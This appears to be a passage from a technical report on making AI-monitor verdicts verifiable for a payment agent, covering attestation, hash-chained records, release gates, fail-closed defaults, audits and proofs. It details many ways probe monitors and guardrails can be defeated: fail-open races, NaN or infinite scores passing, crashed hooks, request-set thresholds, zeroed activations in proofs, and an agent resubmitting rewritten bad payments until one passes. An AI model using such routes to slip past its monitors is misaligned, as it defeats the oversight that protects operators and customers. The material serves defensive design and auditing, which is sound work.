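*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* also uses batches, in which the TEE puts the hashes of many results into a Merkle tree and requests one report for the root. With 98-millisecond reports, the payment service could collect about 98 actions while the previous report was in progress. Each action would come with seven neighbouring hashes, 224 bytes in all. The average action would wait about 49 milliseconds for its batch to close and another 98 for the report, which is acceptable for a payment but slow for an agent that makes hundreds of small tool calls.

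A signature made with the signing key S reveals less about the machine's current state than a new hardware report does. Suppose somebody loads a new program an hour after launch and the machine records it in a runtime register. The next hardware report would show the changed register, but signatures made with S would not reflect the change.

The key can also leak. An attacker who reads it from memory, through a software bug or a physical attack on the TEE, can sign false verdicts on any computer for as long as relying parties accept S. Requiring a separate report for every action would force the attacker to return to the attested machine each time, but this protection is limited because an attacker who controls the virtual machine can request a hardware report on false data.

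The operator can reduce both problems by renewing the report often, with a new nonce each time. The default interval in MITRE's draft is one minute, so at 1,000 actions a second each report would cover 60,000 verdicts. Keys should also expire. Phala tells customers to check the expiry date of its attested keys before relying on them.

Wang and Tian's design, built for gateways that pass requests on to several model providers, is close to what the payment agent needs. One attestation ties the nonce, the measurement and both keys together, and the gateway then signs a record for each request. In controlled tests, the software handled up to 10,650 requests a second. The prototype on Amazon's enclaves completed 30 live requests, which shows that the parts work together but gives little evidence of how they would perform under heavy use.

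### Accepting each verdict only once

A nonce prevents the reuse of a pass only if the gate also keeps track of used nonces. Wang and Tian distinguish verifying a record from accepting it. Anyone can verify a record any number of times, for example in an audit a year later, but the client accepts it only once. The client keeps an entry for each open request with a "done" flag, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the client accepts the record. The client has to check and change the flag in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the record arrived together, it could read the flag as 0 for both and trigger two payments.

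The entry must also survive a crash. If the gate loses its list of open requests in a restart, it cannot check whether it has already used a record. Wang and Tian then require a new request, which for the payment agent means a new nonce and a new verdict. A TEE restart is easier to handle because the new instance has a new signing key. It therefore cannot continue the old instance's sessions, and record 1 under the new key is distinct from record 1 under the old key.

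Nonces have to be long enough that they are unlikely to repeat by chance. Wang and Tian bound the probability of any repeat among ν random b-bit values by ν(ν − 1)/2ᵇ⁺¹. At 1,000 actions a second, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77 seconds with 32-bit nonces, while the probability of a repeat in a year is below 1 in 10¹⁷ with 128-bit nonces.

### Checking the 4,800-euro payment

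*AIR v1* separates the check of a receipt from the check of the attestation behind it. The payment agent's release gate can do the same and check the attestation once for each key, or each time the report is renewed:

1. It sends a nonce, receives the processor's and the GPU's reports, and follows their certificates to Intel and Nvidia.

2. It compares the measurements with the expected values.

3. It recomputes d from n, K, S, M and G. If d matches, S belongs to the approved software running with version 7 of the manifest.

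When the agent proposes the payment, the gate sends a new nonce for this request. Record 1,042 arrives a moment later, and the gate goes through it:

4. It puts the record into canonical form and checks the record type and the signature under S.

5. It compares the manifest hash with that of the current version.

6. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that nobody has used it yet and that the record has not expired.

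7. It recomputes the input hash from its own copy of the conversation and the published hash of the operator's instructions.

8. It serialises the transfer it is about to send to the bank, adds the salt, hashes the result and compares it with the action hash.

9. It checks that coverage is complete, that the score is a number no greater than 0 and that the verdict is a pass.

10. It checks that the record follows number 1,041.

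11. It changes "done" to 1 and releases the payment.

Now suppose that a faulty or malicious program between the agent and the gate changes the amount to 48,000 euros after the TEE has signed. The record is genuine, so steps 1 to 7 succeed. Step 8 gives this result (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| Source of the hash | Amount | Action hash |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | 4,800.00 euros | 7c1e…90 |
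| Transfer waiting at the gate | 48,000.00 euros | e24b…3d |

The hashes differ, so the gate blocks the payment. The program cannot fix the mismatch by writing e24b…3d into the record, because the signature would then fail at step 4. It can get a new signature for 48,000 euros only if the model itself writes a call for that amount and the probe passes it.

Step 8 works only if the gate hashes the transfer it will actually send. If the gate instead hashed a copy of the action that came with the record, the hashes would match and the bank would still transfer 48,000 euros. Wang and Tian therefore require the client to compute the expected hashes from what it has kept itself, never from objects that arrive with the receipt.

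An auditor who repeats these checks later needs evidence of when the TEE signed, because keys and certificates expire. For example, the certificates behind Amazon's reports last three hours. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls for a timestamp from a trusted authority, issued before any dispute about the result. The gate should also store each record as soon as it arrives. NanoGPT, which resells access to models in TEEs, found in its own tests that one provider's receipts were gone within a day.

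### Linking the records into a chain

A valid record proves nothing about its neighbours. An insider who wanted to hide a verdict could delete its record and leave the others untouched. Hash chains make this visible. In *KNOX*, each entry i updates a running value c:

cᵢ = Hash(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

Here i is the sequence number and mᵢ is the hash of the entry's contents. If each of the payment agent's records includes the previous value of c, and the signature covers that value, record 1,043 depends on record 1,042 and everything before it. Deleting 1,042 leaves a gap in the numbers. Renumbering 1,043 to close the gap would break its signature, and its stored value of c would still not match the value for record 1,041.

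The chain should include blocked payments too. Otherwise, if an insider submitted twenty slightly different versions of a fraudulent email and only the last one passed, the auditor would see that pass but not the nineteen blocks just before it.

If somebody deletes the last records in a chain, such as 1,042 to 1,050, the first 1,041 still form a consistent chain. Somebody outside the operator's control therefore has to hold a recent value of c, called a checkpoint. *KNOX* puts the final value into a hardware report. It treats a consistent chain without a valid report as an unfinished run, and a mismatch in the chain as a sign of tampering. The payment agent could include the latest c in each minute's report. A restart creates a similar weakness because it begins a new chain, so the auditor should compare the last checkpoint under the old key with the last record the operator presents.

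If two servers add to one chain at once, both may build on record 1,041 and produce different records numbered 1,042, which an auditor could mistake for tampering. Quadri's system keeps a separate chain for each run of an agent and uses database locks so that only one writer can add to a chain at a time. For the payment agent, one chain per signing key is enough if the signing program handles one record at a time. Quadri's system also allows for routine deletion of old records by reporting a missing beginning as a "clean cut" instead of tampering. An auditor should compare the date of the cut with the agreed retention period.

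A hash chain cannot reveal a verdict that was never added to it. Zhao proves this by comparing a history in which the agent took only the logged actions with one in which it also took a forbidden action that it never recorded. Both histories produce the same signed log, so nobody can tell them apart by checking it. Zhao also cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026) in which researchers omitted or falsely added entries 28 times in logs kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over those logs detected none of the changes, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

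The auditor therefore still has to match the verdict records against the bank's list of transfers. For stronger evidence, Figuera proposes that each service an agent calls use its own key to sign a receipt for what it received. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts, so for now the manufacturer would probably have to rely on its ordinary bank statement.

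## Blocking the action when the verdict is missing or invalid

A bank statement shows a payment made without a verdict only after the money has gone. To prevent such a payment, the operator has to build the system so that no transfer can happen until a release gate accepts a valid verdict record.

### A check beside the action or in its path

Some guardrails run at the same time as the agent they are meant to stop. In *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc, a user of OpenAI's Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), reported that tools still ran after a guardrail had flagged the input. SkillShield's *The Guardrail Model* attributes this to a race. By default, the guardrail and the agent run in parallel, so a tool call can start before the guardrail has finished. Setting `run_in_parallel=False` makes the agent wait for the guardrail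 to finish.

If the probe ran in parallel with the payment agent's transfer, the bank could send a fraudulent payment despite a validly signed record with the verdict "block". That record would prove only that the probe ran and returned that verdict. If the payment must instead go through a gate that requires a pass, its arrival at the bank is evidence that the gate accepted one first. This inference holds only if the gate's code releases nothing without a pass and nobody can pay by another route.

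### Keeping the credentials behind the gate

The agent should therefore have no bank credentials. Only the gate has the key that the bank accepts for transfers, and the agent can only submit a proposal. The gate checks the verdict record, builds the transfer from the data it has just checked, and sends it to the bank with the key. A fraudster who takes full control of the agent still cannot pay anyone directly.

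If the gate runs on an ordinary server, one of the operator's engineers could copy the bank key and use it elsewhere. The gate can instead run in its own confidential virtual machine, and the key service can release the bank key only to a machine whose attestation report shows the approved gate code. The manufacturer could also run the gate itself, which is simpler to trust but requires staff to maintain it. In either case, somebody has to cancel old bank keys. Employees who pay bills by hand also need separate credentials, so that the bank's list shows which transfers should have a verdict.

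Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers, faces similar problems. It can send each requested change to an outside checker, called an admission webhook, before accepting it. Users can often change the same object through several API versions. A webhook set to match one version exactly will miss changes made through another, but the default setting covers equivalent versions. Some webhooks also rewrite requests, so a check on the final content belongs in a "validating" webhook, which runs after the rewriting. Likewise, any program that converts currencies or reformats account numbers must run before the payment gate computes the action hash.

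The gate marks a verdict record as used just before it sends the transfer. If it crashes between these two steps, it cannot determine after restarting whether the bank received the payment. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier under which they execute a transfer at most once. If the gate saves this key along with the "used" mark, it can safely send the same transfer again.

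### KNOX, a gate for tool calls

*KNOX*, published in October 2026, describes a working gate with signed decisions. The gate was built for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. The system splits an agent into a planner, which sees only the user's request, and an executor, which does the work and reads outside material that may contain hidden instructions.

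For each request, the planner writes an ordered list of the expected tool calls. The system turns this list into an attested policy manifest, which also specifies the applicable regulations, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system) and stop conditions such as a time limit. The trusted execution environment (TEE) signs a hash of the manifest and the request together, so nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later.

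Every call the executor proposes goes to an attested reference monitor. To check the call against the plan, the monitor compares two hashes:

H(α) = H(eⱼ)

where α is the proposed call and eⱼ is the expected call at position j. The tool, the parameters and the position all have to match. The monitor also checks system calls and stop conditions by exact rules. For regulations it asks a language model, the judge, to label the action compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. It then signs ALLOW or BLOCK.

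Each call, check and result becomes a node in an attested execution graph. A blocked call has a "blocked" node and no output node, so an auditor can see that the executor attempted the call. If the system cannot produce an attestation for an action, the monitor records an interruption instead of executing the action.

The prototype ran on Intel TDX and an H100, with three executor models and 150 to 400 test cases per rule. Its exact comparison blocked every departure from the plan and allowed every planned call. The judge was less accurate, allowing 90% to 96% of compliant disclosures, depending on the executor. It blocked all non-compliant disclosures with two executors but only 81.8% with the third, Gemma-3-12B.

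In a separate test of 100 unauthorised system calls, the monitor stopped 74%. It stopped all the calls that passed through it but only 48% of those that came from inside a running tool. Filters in the operating system's kernel stopped the calls that the monitor missed. The hardware report covers the list of permitted system calls but does not prove that the machine installed the filters, a gap that the paper leaves for future work.

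All four rules together added at most 0.42% to the running time, and no single rule added more than 0.7%. These figures cover the exact checks, hashing and signing, but not the judge's computation or the overhead of the confidential hardware.

KNOX's monitor judges tool calls and does not read activations. Its threat model assumes that the models come from trusted public sources and that the attacker controls only the outside material the executor reads and possibly the host, but the payment agent must also withstand an insider who replaces the probe. An exact plan would also not suit the 4,800-euro invoice, because the planner has not seen the email containing the account number. The payment gate could still keep KNOX's structure and use "a valid verdict record exists for this transfer" as one of its exact rules.

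Two details of KNOX would have to change for real payments. A crash discards its graph if it is still in memory, which does little harm in a test with simulated tools but would erase the evidence of payments already sent. The payment gate should save each record outside the machine before releasing the payment. KNOX's formal definition also blocks an action only if the judge labels it non-compliant. A "not applicable" label calls for a manual check but does not block the action. A payment gate should hold the transfer until someone has checked it.

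### Failures that can pass for approval

A careful gate starts with the decision "block" and changes it to "pass" only after the last check has succeeded. If a gate starts with "pass" and looks for reasons to block, an error halfway through can leave the first value in place. Other failures can also look like approval:

| Failure | How a careless gate releases the payment | What a careful gate does |
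|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Treats silence as consent | Blocks at a fixed deadline and ignores a verdict that arrives later |
| Crash | Its error handler returns "pass" | Starts from "block" |
| Probe not loaded | The score keeps its initial value of 0, which is not above the threshold | Requires the signed manifest hash and full coverage |
| Partial coverage | Uses the score of whichever tokens the probe read | Treats the verdict as missing |
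| Expired attestation | Accepts a signing key because it was valid yesterday | Checks the age of the key's attestation for every payment |
| Malformed record | Reads a missing "blocked" field as false | Rejects missing, repeated or unknown fields and wrong types |
| Non-finite score | Finds that the score is not above the threshold | Checks that the score is finite before comparing it |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach a script, called a hook, that checks each tool call, but the call can go ahead if the script crashes. According to Anthropic's documentation from 2025, the script blocks a call by ending with exit code 2, and other error codes do not block it. A Python script that crashes normally ends with code 1, so the call would go ahead. Later versions have a setting that blocks the call if the hook fails. Operators can use fault-injection tests, which cause each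 failure on purpose, to find failures that let a call go ahead.

### Scores that are not numbers

Khatri reported in September 2026 that float16 overflow in Gemma-3-4B made every activation NaN after blocks 17, 26 and 34, on every dataset and at every batch size and token position. Of the layers tested, only block 3, near the start of the model, gave finite values.

A probe at block 17 would therefore score every action as NaN, regardless of its weights, and a gate that blocks only scores above the threshold would release them all. The operator would see a false-alarm rate of zero, and every signature would verify.

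In Khatri's runs the next-token scores were also NaN, so the model could hardly have written a usable transfer. A failure that affected only the probe's input, while the model still worked, would be more dangerous. This could happen if the engine ran the model in bfloat16 and converted the activations for the probe to float16, which has a much smaller range.

The payment manifest's rule, to pass only if s ≤ 0, blocks NaN but does not catch every overflow. Suppose one component of h is 70,000 and has a weight of −0.00001, and the rest of the score, including b, is 1.5. The correct score is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, which blocks the payment. In float16, whose largest finite value is 65,504, the 70,000 becomes infinity, the score becomes −∞, and the payment passes. The gate therefore has to check that the score is finite as well as low enough, and it has to do this before applying the sigmoid, which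 would turn −∞ into an ordinary-looking 0.

A probe that takes the maximum score over many tokens can also hide a NaN score. Its code may update the maximum only when the next score is greater. NaN is never greater, so the code skips that token and returns a normal maximum for the others. The coverage count should therefore include only tokens with finite scores.

Khatri advises operators to detect such failures and refuse to continue. LiteLLM is an open-source proxy that passes requests on to many model providers. Its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a plug-in that detects these failures by accepting only a number from 0 to 1 as a score. NaN, infinite values, text and missing scores all count as a failed check, but by default the request still proceeds.

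### Fail-closed and fail-open in numbers

When a verdict is missing or invalid, a fail-closed gate blocks the action and a fail-open gate releases it. If a service handles a million actions a day and its probe is unavailable for 0.1% of them, the gate will either block 1,000 actions a day or release them unmonitored.

To compare the two policies, suppose also that 100 of the million actions are bad, and that the probe catches 43% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

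| Policy and timing | Legitimate actions blocked per day | Bad actions released per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed, outages at random | 10,989 | 56.9 |
| Fail-open, outages at random | 9,989 | 57.0 |
| Fail-open, all bad actions during outages | 9,989 | 100 |

Fail-open is risky because fraudsters can choose when to act. If they can cause or notice an outage, they can send all 100 bad actions during it, and the probe catches none of them. If outages are random, fail-open looks worthwhile, because it avoids blocking 1,000 legitimate actions a day and lets through one more bad action every ten days.

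A fail-open gate thus gives attackers a reason to break the probe. They might flood the service with requests, or attach a document so long that the probe misses its deadline. If the gate fails closed, an email that makes the probe fail for one request blocks only the fraudster's own payment. However, anyone who can disable the probe for all requests can stop everyone's payments, which could appeal to a saboteur or an extortionist.

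The case for fail-open is strongest where blocking does more damage than a missed check. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a Kubernetes course, recommends it for most policy checks, unless the operator can prove that the checker is more reliable than the system it guards. The course describes an outage in which a failed webhook blocked every change to a cluster, including the changes needed to repair the webhook. It also advises operators to exempt the parts needed for recovery, which would prevent this deadlock even under fail-closed. Likewise, engineers repairing the payment probe should not need the payment gate's approval to restart it.

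Average probe downtime of 0.1% could mean 86 seconds every day or nearly nine hours once a year. A supplier with a 30-day invoice can wait nine hours, but an agent that reroutes traffic around a broken network link may do more harm by waiting than by acting without a probe. For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, failing closed (blocking the action when there is no valid verdict) is the better default.

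### What existing products do by default

Product defaults vary widely, even for similar checks. Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a content filter on the language models it hosts. OpenAI publishes a library of guardrails for developers, and Acteon is an open-source gateway for automated actions. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a second LiteLLM plug-in.

| Check | Default when the check fails | What the caller or operator sees |
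|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission webhook | Blocks the change | Rejection count that separates errors from refusals |
| Microsoft content filter (November 2025) | Returns the text unfiltered | Error note inside an otherwise successful reply |
| LiteLLM with Cygnal | Lets the request proceed | "Failed to respond" status in the log |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | Blocks the request | Error message |
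| OpenAI guardrail library | Continues | Result "tripwire not triggered" |
| Acteon with its language-model guardrail | Denies the action | Reason for the denial and an error count |

The OpenAI library's default mode, "Fail-Safe", is risky for anyone who keeps records, because a program that reads only the tripwire result cannot distinguish a clean input from a check that never ran. The library's stricter mode, "Fail-Secure", raises an error instead. Acteon has the opposite default, on the grounds that operators who turn on a safety check expect the action to stop if the check cannot run.

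Software may not use the default of the platform it runs on. According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, version 2.13 of KEDA, an add-on that adjusts the capacity of Kubernetes services, registered its webhooks as fail-open. A product can also have different defaults for different failures. Fiddler's guardrail blocks requests if its server is unreachable, but lets them through if the server responds and one of its internal detectors has failed.

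In NeuralTrust's guardrail, the fail-open setting lets traffic through unchecked after any reply except a normal success, including rejected credentials and "too many requests". An expired password could therefore turn off the check for all traffic, and an attacker could try to do the same by sending enough requests to exceed the limit.

### Between blocking and releasing

A retry is the easiest response to a missing verdict, and a short deadline leaves time for one. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds for a webhook by default, and LiteLLM's Cygnal plug-in waits 30. A million actions a day is about 12 a second, so with a 30-second deadline, about 350 actions would be waiting at any moment during an outage. A linear probe's score is ready almost as soon as the call is complete, so the payment gate could stop waiting after two seconds and request a verdict from another machine, with a new nonce.

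If two machines fail independently, each 0.1% of the time, both will be down for only one action in a million. But they probably share a manifest, software and certificates, so one expired certificate could stop both.

The gate should retry only when there is no verdict, not when the verdict is "block". Suppose the agent could submit up to five versions of a bad payment, rewriting it after each block, and the probe had an independent 43% chance of catching each version. The chance of catching all five is 0.43⁵, or 1.5%, so 98.5% of bad payments would get through.

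Another option is to send the action to a second monitor, such as a language model. This takes far more computation than a probe, but an operator can still do it for 1,000 actions a day. The second monitor needs its own manifest, and the record has to name it. Otherwise an auditor would take the action's release as evidence that the probe ran. If the second monitor is weaker than the probe, attackers again have a reason to cause probe outages.

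People can review the remaining actions. Reviewing 1,000 actions at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, or roughly one working day for four people, so manual review suits large payments better than routine ones. The gate must then require a signed approval for the exact transfer, so that nobody can change the amount after the review.

In read-only mode, the agent can still read invoices and prepare payments, but the gate blocks it from sending anything until the probe is working again. The operator has to choose the permitted tools carefully, because opening a web page counts as reading but can also send data out. A fraudster's instruction could make the agent put confidential data in the page's address.

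### Emergency overrides

Sometimes a payment cannot wait for the probe. The Kubernetes documentation includes an example of an override called "breakglass", a rule that skips the webhook for users with a special permission. The webhook never receives those requests, so it cannot record the bypass.

The payment gate should handle overrides itself. An authorised person uses their own key to sign a record that covers one transfer only and gives the transfer's hash, the reason and an expiry time a few minutes away. The gate checks the signature, adds the record to the same chain as the verdicts, notifies the manufacturer and then pays. The record type is "override", never "pass", so an auditor can count overrides separately and ask about each one. The flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for contractors left no such record.

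Ordinary settings can also hide overrides. LiteLLM's Cygnal plug-in lets a request set its own threshold, which overrides the configured one, although this may require a paid licence. A caller who set the threshold to 1 would turn off nearly all flags. The payment gate should take its threshold from the signed manifest and ignore any value in the request.

### Streaming text before the verdict exists

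A gate can easily hold a tool call until it is complete, because no one needs to see it before then. Text is harder to hold because many services display it while the model is still writing. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a guardrail toolkit that handles text in chunks of 200 tokens. By default, the toolkit sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream stops, but the user already has the chunk, which is long enough to contain a password or a full set of bank details.

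Amazon Bedrock scans each part of the text before sending it by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. An optional asynchronous mode sends the text immediately and scans it in the background. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default that waits for the complete answer. With streaming on, the output checks run while the text is being displayed.

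Waiting for a verdict noticeably delays the output. In a small test of 20 requests, NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average of 0.55 seconds to the first token with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The faster time comes from the setting that sends text before checking it. Checking each chunk before sending it would take longer, because the chunk has to fill first. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk fills in 4 seconds and a 20-token chunk in 0.4 seconds.

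Small chunks work better with activation probes than with text classifiers. A classifier must run ten times as often with chunks of 20 tokens as with chunks of 200, while a probe can score every token from activations that the model computes anyway. But a probe may detect a leak only near its end, after the gate has released the earlier chunks. Holding back the latest 50 tokens as well would give the probe more text to score, but would add another second of delay.

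Each chunk needs its own verdict record containing a hash of all the text so far, and the gate releases the chunk only after checking that record. When the verdict is "block", the record should also include the number of tokens the user had already received, so that an auditor can distinguish an answer that nobody saw from one that stopped after 600 tokens.

Streamed text can also trigger an action before the answer is complete. Some chat programs load an image as soon as the model writes the image's web address, which may contain stolen data. The chat program should therefore load nothing from an answer until the gate has accepted the final verdict.

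## Checking by recomputation or cryptographic proof

In the designs so far, the release gate accepts a verdict record because hardware attestation identifies the software that signed it. Song, whose FlashProve-Next system generates proofs for the replies of commercial language models, objects that this shifts trust to the chip maker's root keys, firmware and protection against side channels (leaks through timing, for example). Relying on attestation also limits the operator to GPUs with a confidential mode, which excludes other AI chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Song also rejects signed receipts, because the party under suspicion signs them. Generating the signing key inside a TEE avoids this problem, but only for people who trust the TEE.

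A relying party that does not trust the operator can ask an auditor to rerun the model and the probe on a sample of payments. The operator can also supply a cryptographic proof that covers either the probe's arithmetic alone or the model's computation as well.

### Recomputing a random sample

For each payment, the operator saves the tokens of the prompt and the tool call, the activation h and the score s. It hashes this record with a salt to make one leaf of a Merkle tree, and sends the tree's root to the auditor every evening. The auditor chooses some payments at random only after receiving the root, and the operator hands over the records for those payments. The auditor checks the records against the root, runs the recorded tokens through its own copy of the model, and recomputes h and s.

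If the auditor chose the payments before the root was fixed, the operator could leave the probe off all day and then compute scores for only those payments. Even when the root is fixed first, an evening root shows only that the scores existed by the evening. To show that a score existed before its payment was released, the gate has to hold the payment until the auditor's server has received the leaf for that score.

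Suppose the operator skipped the probe for a fraction p of all payments and invented their scores. A randomly chosen payment has a genuine score with probability 1 − p, so k independent choices all land on genuine scores with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The auditor therefore finds at least one invented score with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of payments went unmonitored, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one unmonitored payment. For the same confidence, the auditor needs 29 checks if 10% went unmonitored and 2,995 if 0.1% did. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction unmonitored, whether the operator made 30,000 payments or 30 million.

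Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread failures, such as a flag that switches off monitoring for a whole platform, but poor at finding a single fraudulent payment. If an insider bypassed the probe once in a million payments, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. The auditor can reduce this weakness by checking every payment above, say, 10,000 euros and sampling the rest. The auditor should draw the sample from the bank's list of transfers, because a sample drawn from the tree would miss any payment the operator left out.

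Each check requires one run of the model over the recorded tokens. The model can process them all in parallel, as it does with a prompt, so a check usually takes less time than generating the original reply. Storing one 8-kilobyte activation for each of a million payments takes only about 8 gigabytes. Existing systems store even less. For example, TOPLOC, which Song describes, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and tolerates the rounding differences between GPUs.

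The harder requirement is giving the auditor access to the model's weights, the operator's private instructions and the customers' messages, which a company with a secret model will show to very few outsiders. The manufacturer then has to trust the auditor, and learns of a bad payment only after the money has gone.

### Committing to features instead of activations

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, April 2026) describes a protocol for catching an operator that advertises one model and serves a cheaper one. The checker does not rerun the model for every reply. The protocol uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a grammatical role or a topic.

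For each token, the operator keeps the 32 strongest features and their values. It hashes them into a leaf of a Merkle tree, together with the token's position, the names of the model and the SAE, the layer, a nonce, and hashes of the input and output. It publishes the root with the reply. The checker picks random positions, receives their features and verifies them against the root. It compares the features with reference values that Liu measured on the genuine model for 96 prompts, and calculates an average distance in units of the variation between honest runs on different software. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three models tested, the checker rejects any average above 1.509, the highest in 112 honest runs.

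The protocol caught all the attackers tested, of which there were 17 according to the abstract and 33 according to the appendix. They included other companies' models and small models trained to imitate the genuine model's features. The most successful imitation had a distance of 4.19, which is 2.78 times the threshold. The commitment added at most 2.1% to the running time with 32 requests in a batch, and 18.5% with one.

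Liu also tested 11 of the attackers against an older kind of scheme, in which the checker asks for internal values only after the reply. All 11 passed, because a dishonest operator could send only the checker's questions to the genuine model. All 11 failed when the commitment was in place.

However, Liu acknowledges that the commitment does not itself prove that the features came from the served input. An operator could serve a model that needs less compute and run the genuine one alongside it just to produce the features. Liu's main answer is that this would save the operator almost nothing, because on the tested system, producing the features this way took 97% as long as serving the genuine model.

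That argument does not work for the payment agent, because an insider who wants to steal 48,000 euros will pay for an extra run of the model. The insider could run it on a harmless invoice and commit the resulting features under the hash of the fraudulent one. An auditor who reruns the model on the recorded tokens would notice. The 32 features also only approximate h, so an auditor can't use them to recompute the probe's score exactly. An operator with a linear probe should commit to h itself.

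### How closely the scores have to match

Because of rounding, an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same score. In Khatri's tests with 768 probes, these differences changed only 0.076% of verdicts at the last prompt token, but 12.9% at the 20th generated token when the two runs had produced different text.

Rerunning a model often produces different text. With bfloat16 numbers, changing only the batch size caused a quarter of the runs to diverge by the 20th token. A slight rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. An auditor should therefore feed the model the recorded tokens, including those of the tool call, because asking it to write the payment again could produce a different payment, and the auditor would then score the wrong text.

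Even then, rounding changes about 0.15% of verdicts, so an honest operator would have at least one changed verdict in a sample of 300 payments about 36% of the time. Comparing scores within a tolerance is fairer than comparing verdicts, and it also reveals more. With a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor would read the results like this:

| Recorded score | Auditor's score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
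| −1.20 (pass) | −1.18 (pass) | Scores agree |
| −0.01 (pass) | 0.02 (block) | Verdict differs, but rounding explains it |
| −1.20 (pass) | 0.90 (block) | Wrong model, probe or activations, or an invented score |
| −1.20 (pass) | −2.60 (pass) | Same verdict, but the same suspicion |

The operator and the auditor can set the tolerance by replaying honest payments with different batch sizes and measuring how far the scores move. In Khatri's runs, changing the batch size typically moved the activations by about 1% in bfloat16 and about an eighth of that in float16, which keeps three more binary digits.

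An insider could exploit the tolerance by lowering b by 0.01, which would stay within it for every payment. Rounding errors, however, occur in both directions. At the 20th token, Khatri counted 6,671 changed verdicts in one direction and 6,813 in the other. The auditor can therefore also check whether the differences average out to zero. If they have a standard deviation of 0.02, their average over 300 payments has a standard error of about 0.001, so a constant shift of 0.01 would be easy to detect.

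Khatri also warns against comparing overall accuracy. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, accuracy moved only a ninth to a half as much as the share of verdicts that changed. An auditor who compared only daily pass rates would undercount changed verdicts for the same reason. An operator that wants exact matches can use GPU programs whose rounding does not depend on the batch, which some serving engines now offer.

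### Proving only the probe's arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince anyone that it knows secret numbers satisfying agreed equations, without revealing the numbers. For the payment, the operator would prove that it knows h, w and b such that the hash of w and b matches the hash in the manifest, the hash of h matches the hash in the verdict record, and w·h + b is at most 0.

Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the operator multiplies each component by a scaling factor such as 2¹⁶ and rounds it. Negative numbers become numbers just below the prime, so "at most 0" has no direct meaning. The proof must instead show that −s is between 0 and some limit, such as 2⁴⁰.

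Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, combine a monitor with a proof of this kind. The monitor checks whether a model's answer follows from the documents it was given. It averages the activations of the most important words in the answer into a vector a, and compares a with a vector e for the documents:

D² = (a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the vectors normally vary little. The monitor flags the answer if D is above a threshold. On medical questions with Llama-3-8B, the monitor ranked a supported answer above an unsupported one 94.2% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4o. The monitor took 0.77 milliseconds and the proof another 11.2 milliseconds, while GPT-4o took about five seconds.

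The proving time of 11.2 milliseconds suggests that the timed circuit was much smaller than the full quadratic rule. The appendix describes the number field (that of the BN254 curve), the public inputs and the secret ones, but does not give the length of the vectors. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 components, so a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications, while the full quadratic rule needs about 4,096², or 16.8 million. Proving that many in 11.2 milliseconds would mean 1.5 billion a second. That is several hundred times the roughly 3.3 million table cells a second that FlashProve-Next covers on one large GPU, though the two systems are not directly comparable. The paper's cost figures also conflict. The main text gives $0.0017 for a query with a proof checked on the Arbitrum blockchain, while the appendix gives $1.09 for the check alone.

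The paper also gives the proof system as Groth16 in some places and Halo2 in others. The choice affects whom the relying party has to trust. Groth16 needs a setup for each circuit, in which somebody generates secret random numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a language model's computation layer by layer, uses a version of Halo2 that needs no such setup.

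A linear probe is the better choice for an operator that wants to prove its verdicts. Hashing h and w inside the proof would take more work than the multiplications. Based on Song's estimates for a hash function designed for such proofs, the hashing would take about 49,000 table cells, twelve times the number of multiplications.

The bigger problem is that the proof in *LatentAudit* doesn't show that the activations, h, came from the model. The operator supplies them as a secret input, and the circuit's two equations cover only the subtraction and the distance. For the payment probe, the operator could skip the model and enter 4,096 zeros. The score would then be b, or −3.1, and the operator would have a valid proof that the payment passed.

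The proof therefore covers claim 4, that the system computed the verdict correctly, but not claim 3, that the activations belong to this payment. It becomes useful when something else establishes that h came from this payment, such as an auditor's random reruns or a measured serving engine that signs a hash of h. Even then, an auditor who is allowed to see w and h can do the 4,096 multiplications directly. The proof is worth using only if the operator wants outsiders to check verdicts without seeing the probe or the activations, which may reveal private text.

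### Proving the model's computation

To show that h came from the model, the operator has to prove that the billions of multiplications that produced it were done correctly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) does this for complete replies. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, proving the payment agent's 3,400-token prompt would take about 40 minutes.

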